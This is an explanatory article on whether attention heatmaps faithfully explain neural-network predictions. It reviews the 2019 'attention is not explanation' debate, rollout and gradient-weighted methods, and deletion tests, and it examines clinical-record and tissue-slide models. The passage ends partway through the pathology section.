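# Attention heatmaps as explanations in medicine, biology and computer vision after 2021

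## What is an attention heatmap, and why was it doubted as an explanation?

An attention heatmap shows the weights a neural network uses to average its inputs. Many networks that process text, images or biological sequences contain a component called attention, which gives each input (a word, an image patch or a position in a protein) a share of a fixed total and uses these shares as the weights. The heatmap colours each input by its weight. In medicine and biology, heatmaps usually accompany a prediction. For example, a classifier labels a tissue slide "tumour", and a figure shows the slide with some regions in red. Readers naturally assume that those regions led to the label.

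Researchers in language processing accepted that reading for several years. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, quote a typical sentence from 2016: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". They tested this claim and found that it mostly failed for the networks they tried. Papers on patient records, tissue slides, medical images, proteins, genomes and single cells have nevertheless continued to present the maps as explanations. Whether that is a mistake depends on the kind of map and what the researchers take it to show.

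### From scores to colours

Attention comes in many variants, but Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reduce them to a common core: compute a nonnegative weight for each input so that the weights sum to one, multiply each input's vector by its weight, and add up the results. Suppose a network has turned its inputs into vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, the "values", and has given each input a score $s_i$ for how well it matches what the network is looking for at that point. Then

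$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad z = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i .$$

The first step, the softmax, turns any list of scores into weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 1.95, 0 and 0.69 become weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The second step forms the average $z$, which the later layers use to compute the prediction.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models, the score $s_i = q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}$ is computed from two further vectors, a query $q$ and a key $k_i$, each with $d$ entries. The score doesn't depend on the value vectors, so an input can receive a large weight even when its value vector hardly changes the output. A heatmap doesn't show this because it displays only the weights $\alpha_i$.

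For a clinical note, the inputs are tokens (words or parts of words), and the heatmap shades each token according to its weight. The hospital discharge summaries in one of Jain and Wallace's tasks average 1,858 tokens, so the mean weight is about 0.0005. A whole-slide image, which is a digitised microscope slide, is too large for a network to process in one piece. Software cuts it into thousands of patches, the network computes a weight for each, and the heatmap colours each patch's location on the slide according to that weight. These models usually learn by multiple instance learning, in which the training data include a label for the whole slide but none for individual patches. Much of the heatmaps' appeal is that they seem to supply a location that nobody annotated.

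A vision transformer cuts an ordinary image into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) describes turning the squares' scores into a picture by arranging them in a grid and enlarging the grid to the size of the image by interpolation. The smooth contours in published figures come from the interpolation, because each square has only one score. A DNA model weights single bases or short runs of bases. Its map is a coloured strip along the sequence, or a square grid if the figure shows how each position weights every other.

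In all four cases, somebody has to choose the colour scale. With thousands of inputs, nearly every weight is tiny. If a figure stretches the scale so that the largest weight is deep red, red only means that a weight is high for that slide or note, and red regions from different patients may have different weights.

### Raw weights, rollout and gradient-weighted attention

A slide model with one attention layer gives each patch one weight, so there is one obvious map to draw. A transformer stacks many attention layers, and each layer runs several attention computations ("heads") in parallel. A small model with six layers and eight heads therefore produces 48 matrices of weights for a single input. In each matrix, row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ places on all positions. Transformer classifiers usually add an extra token that has no content of its own and collects information from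 the others. Its final vector goes to the output layer, and maps of a prediction normally show that token's row. The three common maps differ in how they reduce the 48 matrices to one.

The simplest choice is raw attention: take the last layer $L$, average over its $H$ heads, and ignore everything below.

$$M_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} A_h^{(L)}$$

The trouble is that by the last layer the vector at position 5 is no longer a vector for token 5. Every layer has mixed in material from other positions, so a weight on position 5 is a weight on a blend. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the blend back to the input. Write $\bar A^{(l)}$ for the head average in layer $l$ and $I$ for the identity matrix:

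$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad M_{\text{rollout}} = \hat A^{(L)} \hat A^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}$$

Rollout includes the identity matrix because a transformer adds each layer's input back to its output, so each position keeps part of its own content. Multiplying the layers' matrices sums the contributions of every route from an input to the classification token. If the classification token draws 0.4 of its content from position 3 in the second layer, and position 3 drew 0.5 of its content from input 7 in the first, that route adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to input 7's score.

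Abnar and Zuidema checked both maps on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, recorded how far the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared the resulting ranking of words with the ranking from each map (a correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation). Raw attention correlated at 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last, where rollout reached 0.71. The gain did not carry over to a larger pretrained model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. There they compared the maps with gradients instead, and the correlation was close to zero for both raw attention (0.09) and rollout (0.13). They advised caution because the method rests on "many simplifying assumptions". It assumes that attention combines linearly from layer to layer, and it leaves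 out the values and the other computations between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly describes rollout as propagation through the attention matrices and distinguishes this from the exact evolution of the network's internal states.

Rollout has a further limit, which Chefer and colleagues pointed out: the formula contains nothing about the output. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" and the map for "cat" are the same map. Gradient-weighted attention brings the output in. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by its gradient, that is, by the rate at which the score $y_c$ of class $c$ would rise if that weight rose slightly:

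$$G^{(l)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \left( \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_h^{(l)}} \odot A_h^{(l)} \right)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + G^{(l)} R$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, the plus sign sets negative products to zero, and $R$ starts as the identity matrix and is updated at each layer. Since $R + GR = (I + G)R$, this is still a product over layers, as in rollout, but the gradient determines which attention weights count. Setting negative products to zero discards evidence against the class. The same group's 2020 method has an almost identical formula, but it multiplies the gradient by a relevance score instead of the attention weight. It passes this score back through the whole network, layer by layer. A results table that lists only "Chefer" could refer to either method.

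### Faithfulness, plausibility and the deletion test

Which of these maps is better depends on whether "better" means more faithful or more plausible. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers had been conflating the two. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can have either one without the other.

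Their argument implies that expert judgement cannot establish faithfulness, which matters a great deal for medicine. Experts who need the explanation do not already know how the model reached its output, so they can only compare the map with how a sensible person would have decided. Showing that people work better with the maps does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. They also reject the argument that attention deserves trust because it is a working part of the network. In their view, a claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other, and the test should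 measure the degree of faithfulness, since every method would fail a strict yes-or-no test.

The usual test is deletion. If a map ranks certain inputs highest, removing them ought to change the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, turned this into two scores. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on input $x$, and let $r$ be the top-ranked part of the input:

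$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence drops when the top-ranked inputs are removed, and a large drop supports the map. Sufficiency is the drop when only those inputs are kept, so a small drop is better. Image researchers often remove pixels in steps and measure how performance falls along the way. In their 2020 paper, Chefer and colleagues masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, most relevant first, and computed the area under the accuracy curve, which is lower when accuracy falls faster. Raw attention scored 24.0, rollout 20.1, and their own relevance-based map 17.0.

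Suppose three inputs have the values 2, 2 and 0, and the output is their weighted average. The attention weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) give 1.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.6, and the weights (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) give 0.2 + 1.4 + 0 = 1.6. One heatmap highlights the first input and the other highlights the second, but the output gives no reason to prefer either map. Both maps also give the third input a weight of 0.2, although it adds nothing to the output. Gradient-weighted attention gives that input a score of 0. The gradient here equals the input's value, so the products for the first set of weights are 1.4, 0.2 and 0.

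Suppose the network computed the first set of weights but a figure displays the second. Deleting the input that the figure ranks highest, and letting the softmax redistribute its weight between the remaining two, lowers the output only from 1.6 to 1.56. Deleting the first input instead lowers it to 0.67. A comprehensiveness test therefore detects the wrong map, even though both maps fit the output equally well. A sufficiency test misses it, because the output is 2 whether only the first or only the second input is kept. The arithmetic is this simple only because deleting one input doesn't change the values of the others. That condition fails in any network whose earlier layers mix the inputs, as most of the networks in the 2019 dispute did.

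### The warning and the reply

Jain and Wallace confirmed the arithmetic result in trained networks. They worked mainly with a recurrent network that reads a text forwards and backwards, and tested it on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. They first compared attention weights with two other measures of importance, gradients and the change in output when one word is left out, and found weak agreement. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, agreement between attention and gradients was about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts.

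Next they changed the attention weights and held the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would move the prediction by no more than 0.01 in classification tasks, and they found very different weights for a large share of texts. In one scathing film review, the original map peaks on "waste" and the alternative on "was". The network's output is 0.01, firmly negative, under both, so the two maps suggest different explanations for the same prediction.

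However, when a discharge summary contained a few words that clearly indicated diabetes, moving the attention away from them did change the output. Agreement with gradients for film reviews also rose to about 0.65 in a much simpler network that encodes each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the problem, because its vector for "waste" already carries information from the whole review, so the colour on that word reflects more than the word itself. A slide model that encodes every patch separately is more like the simple network in this respect, so the finding may not apply to it. Jain and Wallace also conceded that gradients are not ground truth either, and that the network's own attention component might never produce the weights their search had found. The title *Attention is not Explanation* is therefore broader than the experiments support. *An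 Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) soon applied the same design to hospital text.

Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim, that attention identifies the important vectors among those entering the attention layer, rather than the important words. They set weights to zero from the highest downwards, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and counted how many they had to remove before the classifier changed its decision. For their recurrent models with attention over sentences, in 84 to 90% of documents neither removing the top-weighted sentence nor removing a random one changed the decision. Ranking by gradient usually changed the decision with fewer removals than ranking by attention. In every model that mixed neighbouring words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without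 such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. They tested only text classifiers and only the final attention layer, so it remained open whether their conclusion applies to the many-headed attention of transformers.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, answered Jain and Wallace within the year. They found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the swapped weights. They argued that the attention component is trained together with the rest of the network, so a search that adjusts the weights separately for each text has a freedom that no real model has. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only one. The simplest of their four tests replaced attention with equal weights for all words. On news topics this lowered the F1 score (where 1 is perfect)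 only from 0.964 to 0.960, so for such tasks there was nothing for attention to explain. On the diabetes notes the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706. A second test compared the weights of networks that differed only in their random starting point, to measure how much the weights normally vary.

The most telling test put the recurrent network's learned attention weights into a simple network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes notes, the simple network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the recurrent network's weights. To get a fairer set of rival weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the first model's predictions while using different attention weights. They found such models, though the weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's, and the simple network scored only 0.503 with them.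 So the original weights do carry information about which words matter for the task. This does not show that the model based its decisions on those words, and Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that their results should "provide pause" to anyone who wants a single faithful account. They concluded that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants plausibility or faithfulness.

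Neither side tested transformers, images or molecules, and the dispute, which Bibal and colleagues surveyed in 2022, never reached a verdict that other fields could simply adopt. Summaries of it still differ. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) repeats Jain and Wallace's two negative answers, while *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) calls the matter an active research question. An applied paper on predicting which laws apply to a court case, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), cites both the warning and the reply and still uses attention as an explanation. It also checks how predictions change when the most-attended sentences are removed, which bears on faithfulness.

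### Three claims a heatmap may carry

A heatmap over a slide or a protein can be used to support three kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence. The first is that the model's prediction depended on the highlighted inputs, which can be examined with deletion tests and similar methods but not by getting an expert's approval. The second is that the map looks right to people who know the subject, which calls for asking them, preferably without telling them what the model predicted. The third is about the world, for instance that the cells highlighted in red drive the disease or that two highlighted positions touch in the folded protein. This needs evidence from outside the model, such as an independent annotation, a known structure or a laboratory experiment.

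A map can easily have one of these three properties and lack another. For example, a classifier might have learned to recognise one hospital's staining because that hospital treats the most advanced cancers. A map that highlighted the stain would be faithful to the classifier, but it would look wrong to a pathologist and reveal nothing about tumours. If the map highlighted the tumour instead, it would look right to the pathologist but misdescribe the classifier. A protein model's attention might also pick out two positions that really do touch, even though the model would predict the same function without them.

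## Do attention weights explain predictions made from patient records?

Attention entered clinical modelling with the promise of making predictions interpretable. In 2016, Choi and colleagues introduced RETAIN, a network for patient histories, as "an interpretable predictive model for healthcare". *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) counts RETAIN among the architectures that learn attention weights directly and offer them as scores for the clinical features. Explaining a prediction then requires no separate method, which is very appealing in a hospital because a risk score alone gives a doctor little to check.

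Two years later the idea reached the written part of the record. Hospitals give each stay a set of codes from the International Classification of Diseases, which they use mainly for documentation and billing. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, trained a network to choose the codes from the discharge summary. One set of weights can't point to the evidence for a dozen different codes, so they used label-wise attention, in which the network learns a separate vector $w_c$ for each code $c$. If $g_j$ is the vector for token $j$ of the note, then

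$$\alpha_{c,j} = \frac{e^{g_j \cdot w_c}}{\sum_k e^{g_k \cdot w_c}}, \qquad v_c = \sum_j \alpha_{c,j}\, g_j .$$

Each code gets its own average of the note, $v_c$, and therefore its own heatmap. The map for diabetes can differ from the map for pneumonia, which attention rollout doesn't allow. Wiegreffe later co-wrote the 2019 reply to Jain and Wallace.

After that dispute, researchers kept presenting attention weights as the explanation. *An Explainable CNN Approach for Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Text* (2021) describes an attention model for diagnosis codes as "providing satisfactory explanations for its internal mechanics". In *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (2022), van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues call their label-wise model "inherently interpretable". In *CVTA* (2026), Joshi and Hauskrecht forecast laboratory values and vital signs with what they call "interpretable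 attention scores".

Attention weights are never negative, so a high weight on blood pressure doesn't show whether the reading raised or lowered the predicted risk. Some developers acknowledged this limit early on, in *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events* (2019) and *Interpretable clinical prediction via attention-based neural network* (2020). The 2019 paper adds that clinicians find large attention heatmaps difficult to interpret in the hospital.

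### Swapping the weights

Within months of their warning about attention, Jain and Wallace worked with Ramin Mohammadi to repeat their experiments on hospital text in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*. One set of notes came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a hospital in Massachusetts. From these notes, their networks predicted whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days, whether the patient would die within a year, and which of 25 acute conditions the patient had. A second set covered 7,174 patients who had hip or knee surgery at Massachusetts General Hospital, for whom the networks predicted readmission for complications.

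Attention improved the recurrent network, an LSTM, which reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, rose from 0.63 to 0.71 for readmission and from 0.74 to 0.83 for death within a year. But logistic regression on simple word counts reached 0.70 and 0.82. Choosing the network for its heatmaps therefore added only 0.01 to the AUROC on each task, compared with a model whose coefficients directly show whether each word raises or lowers the predicted risk, and by how much.

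The weights did poorly as explanations. For the recurrent network, the rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49, depending on the task. It was higher, at 0.55 to 0.89, for a simple network that encodes each word separately, much as it had been for film reviews. For both networks, shuffling the weights or replacing them with very different ones found by search left the prediction unchanged in most cases.

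For one note, the output was 0.694 with the original attention weights and 0.699 with weights chosen to differ from them as much as possible. The relevant words in that note include "tracheostomy" and two mentions of "respiratory failure". Clinical notes repeat information, and moving weight from one mention of a breathing problem to another would hardly change the average. Some of the alternative maps may therefore highlight the same evidence in a different place, which is less alarming than one map highlighting "waste" and another highlighting "was".

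The paper's new experiment is harder to dismiss. Jain and colleagues took the coefficient $\beta_w$ that logistic regression had learned for each word $w$, dropped its sign, and used the result in place of the attention score:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{|\beta_{w_j}|}}{\sum_k e^{|\beta_{w_k}|}} .$$

Putting these fixed weights into the trained recurrent network lowered the AUROC only from 0.71 to 0.69 for readmission and from 0.83 to 0.80 for death, and raised it from 0.79 to 0.81 for knee surgery. The largest drop was from 0.86 to 0.81, in the task with 25 conditions, but a network trained with the fixed weights from the start reached 0.85. The fixed weights often differed considerably from the learned ones.

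Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to searching for rival weights separately for each text doesn't apply to the regression weights, which come from a separate model and give a word the same score in every note. Still, a similar AUROC over thousands of patients doesn't guarantee a similar output for each patient, and a network trained with fixed weights is a different network. The experiment shows that these tasks can be done well without the learned weights, but not whether a given network relied on the words it weighted most. Testing that would have required removing those words, which Jain and colleagues did not do. Their conclusion that treating the weights as explanations is "unwarranted" is reasonable as a statement about the burden of proof.

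### Training the network again

If attention weights reveal which measurements matter in diabetes, networks trained on almost the same people should produce similar weights. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*. They trained networks to recognise who had diabetes among 33,065 participants in a Korean national health survey, using 127 variables that ranged from blood tests to home ownership. They deliberately kept fasting blood glucose among the inputs. Doctors use it to diagnose diabetes, so a good measure of importance should rank it near the top.

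Kim and colleagues divided the participants into ten parts and trained ten networks, each time holding out a different part for testing. Any two networks therefore shared eight of their nine training parts, but the average correlation between their attention weights was 0.01 for a design with one attention layer and 0.1 for a design with twenty. The two designs had AUROCs of 0.948 and 0.968, so poor accuracy was not the reason for the low correlations.

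Two further designs treated the attention values as uncertain and drew them from a normal distribution. Here the average correlations were 0.99 and 0.66, which looks like a remedy until one examines the weights. Kim and colleagues measured how concentrated they were with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares:

$$H = \sum_i \alpha_i^2 .$$

The index is 1 if a single variable gets all the weight and $1/127 \approx 0.008$ if all 127 variables get the same weight. The designs without uncertainty averaged 0.236 and 0.048, and those with it averaged 0.01. In the designs with uncertainty, the ten networks agreed because they all spread the weight almost evenly, which leaves too little contrast for a heatmap to be much use.

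None of the four designs placed glucose among its six highest-weighted variables. Their lists included how much a person walks, whether they receive a basic living allowance and whether they own a house. Age had the largest conventional effect size, followed by fasting glucose and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. Kim and colleagues concluded that researchers should not yet rely on attention to judge the importance of variables in clinical settings.

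That advice is sound for anyone who wants to learn about diabetes, but it doesn't settle whether the weights were faithful. Conventional effect sizes measure one variable at a time, as Kim and colleagues point out, but a network can combine several weak signals. Missing values raise a further problem because Kim and colleagues entered them as 99,999, while recorded values lie between 0 and 1. The networks multiply each weight by the variable's value, so a weight of 0.001 on a missing value adds about 100 to the sum, while a weight of 0.05 on a recorded value adds at most 0.05. Ranking inputs by weight alone could therefore be badly misleading about which ones moved the output.

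Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *When Attention Fails*, extended the retraining test to 1,000 variants of one attention-based LSTM, each starting from different random numbers. They trained the variants on clinical time series with many variables to predict death and to sort patients into severity groups. For the same patient, the attention scores differed significantly from variant to variant, and the networks did not consistently attend to the same pairs of feature and time, such as heart rate at a particular hour. They concluded that attention is unreliable as an interpretability tool for clinical decisions based on such data.

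They also treated the disagreement as a challenge to faithfulness, but this inference doesn't hold. Creatinine and urea both rise in the blood when the kidneys fail. Suppose one network learned to use creatinine and another learned to use urea, and each attention map highlights the substance its network uses. The maps would disagree even though both are faithful. Explanations can also agree without being faithful. The regression weights in the experiment by Jain and colleagues would be identical in every retrained network, whatever each network did with the words. To tell these situations apart, one has to remove inputs within a single network and see how its output changes.

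The disagreement is a much more serious problem when someone reads the map as information about the patient. A hospital would normally install only one of the thousand networks. If a different random start would have moved the highlight from one laboratory test to another, a doctor who uses the highlight to draw conclusions about the illness is relying on a chance result of training. Averaging the weights over many networks might give a more stable ranking, but the average would not describe the network that made the prediction.

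Explanation methods that don't use attention also have trouble with this kind of data. In *Failure Modes*, Yadav and Subbian applied 14 methods to the task of predicting circulatory failure from 231 features, recorded every five minutes for a week. In the two patients they examined in detail, maps based on gradients, or on covering up parts of the input, changed markedly from one five-minute step to the next. Yadav and Subbian counted this as a failure because a patient's condition should hardly change in that time. But a network's computation can change faster than a patient's condition, and a faithful map would then change too, so their criterion tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

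### Masking what the map highlights

A few clinical papers have run deletion tests, and these are more favourable to attention. The model that van Aken and colleagues built, ProtoPatient, predicts discharge diagnoses from admission notes. For each diagnosis it forms the label-wise average $v_c$ and compares it with a learned vector $u_c$ that represents a typical patient with that diagnosis:

$$\hat y_c = \sigma\left(-\lVert v_c - u_c \rVert\right).$$

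The function $\sigma$ turns the distance into a score that is higher when the two vectors are closer. The program also shows the doctor the earlier patient whose vector lies nearest to $u_c$. Van Aken and colleagues argue that the highlights must be faithful because the decision is "directly based on the highlighted parts".

ProtoPatient's developers tested this for three diagnoses (sepsis, bleeding in the brain and pneumonia) by masking the highlighted tokens step by step. Performance fell faster than with any of four other explanation methods. But they applied those four methods to a different model, a transformer called PubMedBERT, so the steeper fall could mean either that ProtoPatient's highlights were better or that ProtoPatient copes less well with missing words. Running the other methods on ProtoPatient would have shown which. The structural argument also has a gap, because a transformer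 has already mixed information from the note's words before ProtoPatient computes its attention weights.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, avoided the first problem by comparing methods on the same models. They used MIMIC-IV, a later database of the same kind, to predict death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). For each task they trained a transformer and two versions of a recurrent network called StageNet, one of them with an added attention layer. They ranked the inputs for about 1,000 samples with six explanation methods, and at random as a baseline. They combined the two deletion scores into a single score for each ranking by multiplying comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency.

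Gradient-weighted attention only works on models with attention, so it could be tested on only six pairings of model and task. It beat random ranking in all six and integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one, in four. Gradient-weighted attention was also about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, which matters for large hospitals. Fan and colleagues estimated that SHAP, a popular method that runs the model on many altered inputs, would take 300 hours to explain the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality task.

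The win counts are only weak evidence that gradient-weighted attention is better than integrated gradients. If the two methods were equally good, gradient-weighted attention would still win at least four of six independent comparisons about a third of the time (22 of 64 possible outcomes). A method no better than random ranking would win all six comparisons against it only once in 64 times, but the comparisons share models and data, so the true chance is higher. Gradient-weighted attention did worst with the transformer on length of stay. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor training, as it was right in only 24% of cases, compared with 58 to 59% for the other two models.

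The study concludes that attention "when leveraged properly" explains predictions faithfully and efficiently. That qualification matters because raw attention weights were not among the six methods tested. The study therefore can't show how the usual heatmap would have ranked, or how much of the success came from the gradient. It is also slightly unclear which method won. The results list it as "Chefer" and cite the group's 2020 paper, but the text describes gradient-weighted attention. Either way, few of the clinical papers with attention heatmaps have used the winning method, so the study provides no evidence that the heatmaps most of them print are faithful.

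Joshi and Hauskrecht tested the weights themselves. For each variable, their model stores the latest value, the time since that measurement and the recent rate of change, and it uses attention across the variables to forecast the next value. On an intensive-care dataset with 37 variables, they set the three largest weights for each forecast to zero, rescaled the rest and measured the squared error again. The error rose by 0.0417, about 18 times the original error of 0.0023. Doing the same with the three smallest weights changed the error by about 0.00001. They concluded that the weights are "indeed faithful".

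The result shows that the attention layer contributes to the forecast and that the large weights matter more than the tiny ones. This was to be expected, because weights close to zero add almost nothing to an average, so removing them can hardly change it in any network. In one of the paper's examples, the top three weights add up to 0.50, so setting them to zero discards half of the average and doubles every other weight. Serrano and Smith, whose procedure Joshi and Hauskrecht followed, had also removed inputs at random and in order of their gradients. Without such comparisons, one can't tell whether attention weights identify the important variables better than another ranking would.

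There is a more basic difficulty, which the masking test doesn't touch. The forecast is a sum of three terms,

$$\hat y = x_t + \hat y_r + \hat y_s ,$$

where $x_t$ is the last observed value of the variable and only the two corrections, $\hat y_r$ and $\hat y_s$, pass through attention. The paper's example is a patient whose blood lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply, was last measured at 16.96. The model forecast 21.33, and the true value was 22.42. The corrections supplied 4.13 and 0.24, so about 80% of the forecast was simply the last lactate reading. Yet the list of attention weights puts bicarbonate first (0.22) and lactate second (0.17). In a second example, for creatinine, the last reading supplied 8.89 of a forecast of 9.34. The weights may be a fair guide to the corrections, but as an explanation of the forecast they leave out its largest part.

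Joshi and Hauskrecht also offer a physiological reason for each of the eight variables with the highest weights in the lactate example. For example, bicarbonate buffers the acid, and a liver enzyme reflects how fast the body clears lactate. But in a critically ill patient, most measurements are somehow related to most others. Joshi and Hauskrecht suggested that limited data or confounding caused the less expected associations in the model's overall pattern of attention. If expected associations count in a model's favour but unexpected ones don't count against it, this kind of check can't identify a bad attention map.

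### Comparing highlights with human evidence

Diagnosis coding allows a better check, because professional coders can mark the words that justify each code. Edin and Borgholt (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, developed a method for this task that combines attention with gradients. Their score, AttInGrad, multiplies a token's attention weight by the size of its input vector times the gradient:

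$$s_j = \alpha_j \left\lVert x_j \odot \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_j} \right\rVert_2 .$$

Here $x_j$ is the token's input vector and $y_c$ is the output for code $c$. A token scores high only if attention weights it heavily and the output is sensitive to it. Edin and Borgholt reported that this method produced better explanations than earlier ones. When they also trained the model to resist small changes to its input, the explanations matched or beat those of a model trained on human-marked evidence.

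Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, tested these models on 61 discharge summaries in which professional coders had marked 586 passages as evidence. The best model highlighted at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases, though exact matches were much rarer. Two members of the team checked the cases with no overlap and found that about half of the highlighted strings had the same meaning as the marked evidence, typically because the same condition appears elsewhere in the note.

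The 80% figure partly reflects the best model's training, in which its developers taught its attention weights to match passages marked by humans. Its highlights may look right for that reason, and whether they are faithful remains an open question. The human annotations are also a less reliable standard than they seem. Two teams of coders annotated the same 118 notes, one marking just enough evidence for each code and the other marking all of it. They agreed on 331 codes, but the smaller set of evidence fell entirely within the larger one for only 55 of them.

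It may not matter much to a coder whether a highlight shows what the network used. Beckh and colleagues assume that it is often enough to guide the coder to the right part of the document. The coder can then read the passage and decide whether it justifies the code. Highlights used this way need to be plausible more than faithful, but they still depend on a competent reader. Kim and Deng (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, found that a coding system more accurate than human coders still required their expertise, given the state of explanation methods.

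Predicting a diagnosis on admission is a harder case, since the note may contain no passage that settles the diagnosis. Two doctors reviewed ProtoPatient's highlights for 203 diagnoses in 20 patient letters and judged them mostly relevant for 150. The highlights were mostly relevant for 78 of the 88 diagnoses that the model predicted correctly, but also for 50 of the 71 that it predicted wrongly. Some of those errors may be real conditions that nobody had coded, and a risk factor can be relevant even if the disease never develops. Still, a doctor who trusted a prediction because its highlights made sense would have accepted many of the wrong ones.

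The highlights that the doctors rejected often fell on punctuation or common words such as "the". Van Aken and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had failed to learn the relevant tokens, mainly for very common diagnoses such as hypertension and anaemia. They may be right, but a transformer can also gather information from the whole note in the vector of a full stop. A heatmap that highlighted the full stop would then accurately show where the model found that information.

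## Do attention heatmaps on tissue slides show what drives the diagnosis?

The standard slide model encodes each patch separately and has a single attention layer, so it avoids the mixing that complicates heatmaps of clinical notes. Raw attention weights should therefore be more likely to explain predictions here than elsewhere in medicine.

### From slide to heatmap

Software first removes the blank glass and cuts the tissue into squares called patches, typically 256 by 256 pixels. At the usual magnification, each patch is about an eighth of a millimetre wide. In *xMIL*, Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) counted an average of 10,454 patches per slide across four datasets.

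An encoder then turns each patch into a vector. Developers usually freeze the encoder, meaning they use an already trained network without changing it, which saves a lot of memory. For example, *Instance causal multiple instance learning for whole slide image classification* (Li, Weng and colleagues, 2026) used a network trained on everyday photographs to turn each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers.

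The next step, attention pooling, comes from Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*. If $h_k$ is the vector for patch $k$, then

$$a_k = \frac{\exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V h_k)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V h_j)\right)}, \qquad z = \sum_k a_k h_k .$$

The network learns the matrix $V$ and the vector $w$. Tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. A patch's score depends only on its own vector, and the other patches affect its attention weight only through the denominator. A final layer turns the average $z$ into the output for the slide, such as the probability of cancer. Training uses only the slide's label.

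Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2022) converted the attention weights to percentiles before drawing the heatmaps in *Accurate Diagnosis and Survival Prediction of Bladder Cancer Using Deep Learning*, and they describe the top of the scale as "the most contribution". Percentiles preserve the order of the patches but not the size of the weights. On a slide with 10,000 patches, the top 100 will be the same red whether they hold 90% of the total weight or barely more than the 1% they would hold if all patches were weighted equally.

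Ilse and colleagues worded their own claim cautiously. They assumed that every patch has a hidden label $y_k$, which is 1 if the patch shows the disease, and that a slide is positive if at least one of its patches is:

$$Y = \max_k \, y_k .$$

"Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning" says that high weights on a positive slide should "ideally" go to the positive patches. It calls attention a "proxy" for patch scores, which the network doesn't compute.

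Later papers tend to leave out the word "ideally". Li and colleagues write that their heatmap reflected the "relative contribution of different spatial regions" to the classification decision. Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2026) write in *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* that attention scores help identify the patches "most relevant to the diagnosis". Even *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology* (2024), which evaluates such maps, introduces them as a way to find the regions that "contribute most" to the prediction.

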